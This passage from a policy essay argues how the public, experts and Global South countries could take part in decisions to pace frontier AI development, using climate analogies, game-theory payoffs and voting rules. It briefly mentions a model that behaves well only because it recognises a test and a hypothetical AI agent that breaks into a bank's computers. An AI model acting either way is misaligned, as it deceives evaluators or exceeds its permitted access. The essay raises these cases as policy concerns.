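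*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post by a supporter of citizens' assemblies, claims that panels chosen by lot can keep up with technology because organisers can reconvene them quickly. Returning members would already know the basics, but deliberation can still be slow. The French convention's 150 members needed seven long weekends.

A better reply is that only some questions go out of date. A panel deciding whether a particular model is safe will usually report too late. If it instead decides what evidence a developer must produce before releasing any powerful model, its answer should still apply to the next one. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* goes further and suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose, just enough to reach legitimate decisions. Deliberation can do this only if developers wait for the result.

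### Decision-makers under pressure from rivals

It is easier to tell whose decisions matter in AI than in climate change, because only a few companies train the most advanced systems, while billions of people burn fuel. Holding those companies accountable is much harder. The residents of Cerrillos could ask a Chilean court to review Google's permit, but people who fear the next AI model can't do the same because there is no permit for it.

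A company that wanted to follow the public's advice would also have to worry about its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let itself relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the tools to pace AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to create them.

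The US government could relieve this pressure by imposing the same limit on all American developers, but so far it has refused, despite public concern about the pace of AI. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House science adviser, told the companies they were free to slow down by themselves. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast. The polls worded their questions differently, and respondents who hold these views may not care enough to change their vote.

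Outside evaluators do not solve the problem on their own. Amodei has compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The same objection applies to a citizens' panel.

Still, the condition is not met because of political choices, which can change. The European Union can already fine developers, and a future American government could require them to do what the current one leaves voluntary. Malawians would then be better protected, but their protection would depend on voters in other countries.

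### What the Global South can withhold

India and China got good terms in the Montreal Protocol because they could have undone much of what rich countries achieved. Some developing countries have things that AI companies want, though few of these would give them that kind of power.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. In 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price, and later replaced the ban with quotas, so it can evidently hold back supplies. But most cobalt goes into batteries, buyers can build up stocks, and the country loses income while it withholds the cobalt. Threatening to withhold it is better suited to winning a higher price or a refinery than to changing how a company tests its AI models.

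Data gives Global South countries even less power. Developers want more text and speech in African and Asian languages, but they have already copied much of what is online. Data workers could strike, but a contractor can often move the work to another country.

A government with spare land and electricity, such as Kenya with its geothermal energy, can set conditions when a company wants to build a data centre. It can probably get a power line or local jobs. It is unlikely to get a say over AI training in California, because the company can build in many other places.

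Access to markets is a more promising source of leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan, South Korea and the EU admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting these conditions would cost a developer 70, and that five markets are each worth 20 to it. If all five insist, refusing costs 100, so the developer complies. If one gives in, refusing costs 80, and the developer still complies. If two give in, refusing costs 60, and the developer can ignore the other three. Each government therefore has to trust the others not to make a separate deal, and companies can offer cheap computing power or a new data centre to the first government willing to make one.

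A ban on sales also has a gap, because a company can keep a dangerous model out of India and still use it in its own offices, for example to develop the next model. The ban would then deprive Indians of the product without protecting them from an accident.

The countries closest to the position of India and China in 1987 are those that could host developers who want to escape the rules. Chesterman notes that companies tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions. If the United States and China imposed strict limits, a country that hosted a leading developer could weaken those limits, so other governments would have a reason to buy its cooperation. But the country would need large supplies of chips and electricity, and specialists willing to move there. The United Arab Emirates might manage this, but Togo could not. A country that threatened to shelter a dangerous project could also face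 sanctions instead of receiving payment.

### Whether a US-China agreement would be enough

If two governments can control the danger by themselves, the rest of the world has little to bargain with. The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, while The Korea Times puts the EU's share at about 5%. Emissions are less concentrated, with the whole G20 producing 80% of them, according to Global Times' *UN chief calls for international cooperation, financial support for climate action* (2026). The United States and China have also agreed about AI before, declaring in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI.

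An agreement between the two would probably be enough until other countries became able to build dangerous systems. Suppose a system above the agreed limit takes 20% of the world's AI computing power to train, and better methods halve this share every year. All other countries together have about 10%, so they could not build the system now even if they pooled everything. After one year, they could. After two years the system would take 5%, about what the EU has by itself, and after four years little more than 1%.

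These numbers are invented, apart from the shares. The two governments could extend the period by refusing to sell chips to others, and more computing power elsewhere would shorten it. But the example suggests that other countries' bargaining power would grow as a slowdown went on. Washington and Beijing could ignore nearly everyone during a pause of a few months, but for a ten-year limit they would need the cooperation of many governments, including some in the Global South.

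It would therefore make sense for the two to offer terms for joining at the start, while few countries can demand major concessions. The Montreal Protocol offered poor terms in 1987 and had to add the Multilateral Fund three years later. Supporters of a purely bilateral agreement can argue that two parties reach agreement faster than 193, which is a good reason to let the two start alone but doesn't justify keeping everyone else out afterwards.

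No such agreement seems close. Eunews reports that Amodei himself would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry responded with a warning against "vicious competition". A bilateral agreement would address the distribution of losses only if the two governments chose to include it.

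### Paying for losses

Money can make up for many of the losses that restraint would cause. A data worker who loses a contract can receive a payment, and a government whose hospitals wait longer for a new system can receive help with their existing systems. These losses are easier to compensate than those from relocation in Fiji, where some people had to leave their burial grounds behind.

The harder question is who would pay. *O actuamos o nos asamos* (2026), an anonymous Spanish-language blog post, reports that Guterres contrasted the roughly $600 million in the loss and damage fund with the nine largest oil companies' quarterly profits of $95 billion. The fund equals about 14 hours of those profits. Climate negotiations have evidently not made it easy to collect money from the companies that gain most.

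AI companies expect to become very rich. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes a potential market of $30 trillion. Half a percent of that would cover the $150 billion that a two-year delay costs Sub-Saharan Africa in the starting case. But companies cannot make payments from revenue they have not yet earned, and the delay itself would reduce that revenue. A levy on their current income would be more reliable, though it would raise less.

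Compensation is no remedy for the worst harm AI itself could cause, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or be paid. The villagers near Lake Manchar could demand money after the flood, but people endangered by AI need protection beforehand. Early participation therefore matters more for AI than for most climate decisions.

### Facts that may be dangerous to share

In the Bangladeshi villages, anyone could walk to a well and see who was using it. But publishing the full results of an advanced model's safety test may reveal trade secrets or show criminals which weaknesses to exploit. Companies can use both reasons to hide results that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they do.

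Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, argues in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) that every check on AI must be open and verifiable. Full openness may go too far for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but participants rarely need the most dangerous details. For example, someone deciding whether a company should have released a model needs to know that it gave useful help in seven of ten attempts, but not what the help was. A few members could check the full record under a duty of secrecy and confirm to the others that the summary is fair, much as judges read classified evidence.

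Under this arrangement, people have to trust whoever writes the summary. This puts them in a worse position than the villagers in Bangladesh, but no worse than most people who rely on a flood model they cannot read.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A village that puts a well in the wrong place can dig another. Larger climate adaptation projects are harder to correct. At Beel Khuksia, farmers' land stayed under water for about seven years, but the damage was limited to that area. With advanced AI, people cannot try several levels of risk and choose the best, because a catastrophe could affect the whole world and nobody can retrieve every copy of a model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

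The possibility of an irreversible catastrophe is a reason for caution, but it does not by itself justify excluding the public from decisions about advanced AI. Executives could not reverse a catastrophe either, and they have more to gain from taking the risk. The possibility is also a reason to oppose rules that let a simple majority approve something irreversible.

A pause is usually easier to reverse than a release, so it is reasonable to make stopping easier than starting. Pauses also harm people, such as a patient who dies before a medicine arrives, and a temporary limit can become permanent once leading companies benefit from it. To reduce these losses, Tang suggests letting safe uses such as translation continue to speed up, and directing computing power to them instead of to the least understood systems.

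Which of the seven conditions hold therefore depends on the decision. A data centre in Santiago meets nearly all of them, because residents understand what it does to their water and a court can stop it. Training a more powerful system meets far fewer, because the danger is hard to measure, training moves faster than most forms of participation, and most of the people at risk can neither bind the developer nor offer it anything. The argument from climate adaptation therefore works for decisions like the data centre but not, as it stands, for training. Designers of new institutions have tried to compensate for the missing conditions, mainly the lack of time and trust.

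### Dividing tasks between publics and experts

An assembly that takes three months is too slow to decide whether to disconnect an AI agent that has entered a bank's computers. Specialists have to make that decision within hours. But they have no special claim to decide how much danger other people should accept, and an assembly can settle that question in advance.

A sensible approach would divide the work between the public and experts. Before any incident, a randomly chosen panel of the public would recommend limits on risk and on emergency powers. For instance, it might propose that officials may shut down a system for up to 14 days without asking anyone, but must then publish their reasons. During an incident, experts would act within these limits. Afterwards, another public panel would hear from the officials, the company and the people harmed, and judge whether everyone had kept to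 the limits.

The limits have to concern things that somebody can observe. Nobody could tell, for example, whether a company had exceeded a limit of "no more than a one in a million chance of catastrophe". A panel could instead recommend that no company release a model while testers cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises the test. On Rodriguez's account, that rule would have delayed Astra.

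*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes something similar for the United States. A council of 100 people from across the country would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions, or sets of written principles for an AI model to follow, from a pool that AI companies would contribute to. Because members would serve for so long, they would not have to start from nothing whenever the technology changes. But they would only select from texts that others had written, and experts from government and industry would compile their training materials. This leaves the agenda largely with the people the council is meant to guide. Non-Americans would have no part in the process.

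The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on temporary groups chosen by lot and recommends paying more attention to lasting democratic publics. The criticism is strong when it comes to reviewing past conduct, because a panel disbands after its report, while a union of data workers or a consumers' association can ask every year whether a company kept its promises. Such organisations represent their members rather than the population, so they are better at checking whether companies respect limits than at setting those limits for everyone.

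The planned Citizens' Track on AI would let panels regularly address governments at the United Nations' dialogue, but a government would still have to adopt any limits the panels recommended.

### A witness to a joint slowdown

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want the public to help make a slowdown possible. They see two races, one between companies and one between countries. American companies and officials oppose binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win, so ending the race between countries would also remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

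They compare both races to a *stag hunt*, a story that goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All the hunters prefer the stag, and they go after hares only if they stop trusting one another. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

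The payoffs in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to China.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government does better to slow down if it is sure the other will slow down (4 rather than 3), and to race if it is sure the other will race (2 rather than 0). Let *p* be the probability that the other side slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 50% will race even though it would prefer a joint slowdown. If credible reports raise its confidence to 80%, it will slow down without being forced to.

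Trust becomes harder with more participants. If a developer has eight rivals, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all eight do so is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Because this is slightly less than two-thirds, even nine quite trustworthy developers could end up racing.

Landemore and Tang argue that confidence requires both verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who are engaged by a company and judge it by its own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

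The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and the stag hunt becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Landemore and Tang deny that the races are prisoner's dilemmas, but Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes this will not slow down just because he trusts China to slow down too.

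Verification can help even then, if the side that slowed down can quickly start again. Suppose it detects a breach with probability *d* and immediately resumes the race. Cheating is then worth 5 if undetected and 2 if detected, or 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 when *d* is more than one-third. Inspectors could therefore miss some breaches, but they would have to be fast, because a few months' lead could be very valuable. Karpf's objection that monitoring needs penalties is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where the resumed race is the penalty, but it is weaker for a true stag hunt.

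It is less clear what an assembly would add to the inspectors. Ordinary people cannot detect a hidden training run, but they could observe whether each country let the inspectors in and whether anyone changed the report before it came out. They would be valuable because neither Washington nor Beijing had chosen them. But an assembly of 105 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from China, who might come under pressure from their government, and American officials might not believe them. Members of the 2021 global assembly also tended to treat experts as teachers, and members who simply repeated what the inspectors said would add little assurance.

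### Evaluators from the Global South

Experts from countries without leading AI companies could be more useful witnesses. An evaluator from Brazil or Kenya can read technical evidence, and neither the United States nor China would have appointed them. They may also look for failures that matter at home, such as unsafe answers in Swahili. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They could reserve some of these evaluator positions for people from the Global South without waiting for a treaty.

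Finlay recommends linking the existing network of government evaluators with the United Nations' scientific panel. She also mentions a forthcoming report on AI safety from the Global South. Both could help find candidates and decide what they should test.

However, evaluators' access would need protection. An order like the one that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 would shut out a Kenyan evaluator when an outside view might matter most, so the government issuing it would have to promise an exception in advance. Evaluators would also need salaries that do not come from the company and some independence from their own governments, since a minister who hopes for a data centre may not welcome a critical report.

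These seats would improve the shared facts and perhaps the trust between rivals. They would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

### A double majority for AI

If governments create the international institution that the Finnish-Norwegian call asks them to explore, they could borrow the Montreal Protocol's double-majority rule. Suppose the institution has ten seats for countries with large AI industries and ten for all other countries, and a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each group. A decision would then need 14 votes, including at least six from each group, so five members of either group could block it. Neither group could act alone to impose limits that shut the other out or to give itself access to technology that its owners considered dangerous.

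Deciding which countries belong in each group is difficult. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but on AI its interests are often closer to those of the United States than to Malawi's. If the two leading countries formed their own group, a majority would require both of them, so each would have a veto, as in the Security Council. If they shared a group with eight smaller AI powers, those eight could outvote them, and neither would be likely to join.

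A double majority also favors whatever happens by default when members cannot agree. In a fund, deadlock means that no money goes out, but in AI it could mean that companies keep racing. Using different rules for different decisions would be safer. Technical staff could order a short halt of fixed length when a system passes a danger threshold that members had agreed on earlier. Only a double majority could end the halt early. Making it permanent would also take a double majority, so that today's leaders in AI could not use an emergency to keep everyone else behind.

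The United States and China have little reason to accept such rules as long as they can slow AI down, or refuse to, without anyone's help. They would have more reason once other countries could build or host dangerous systems of their own. But an institution founded only then might come too late to control the systems it was created for.
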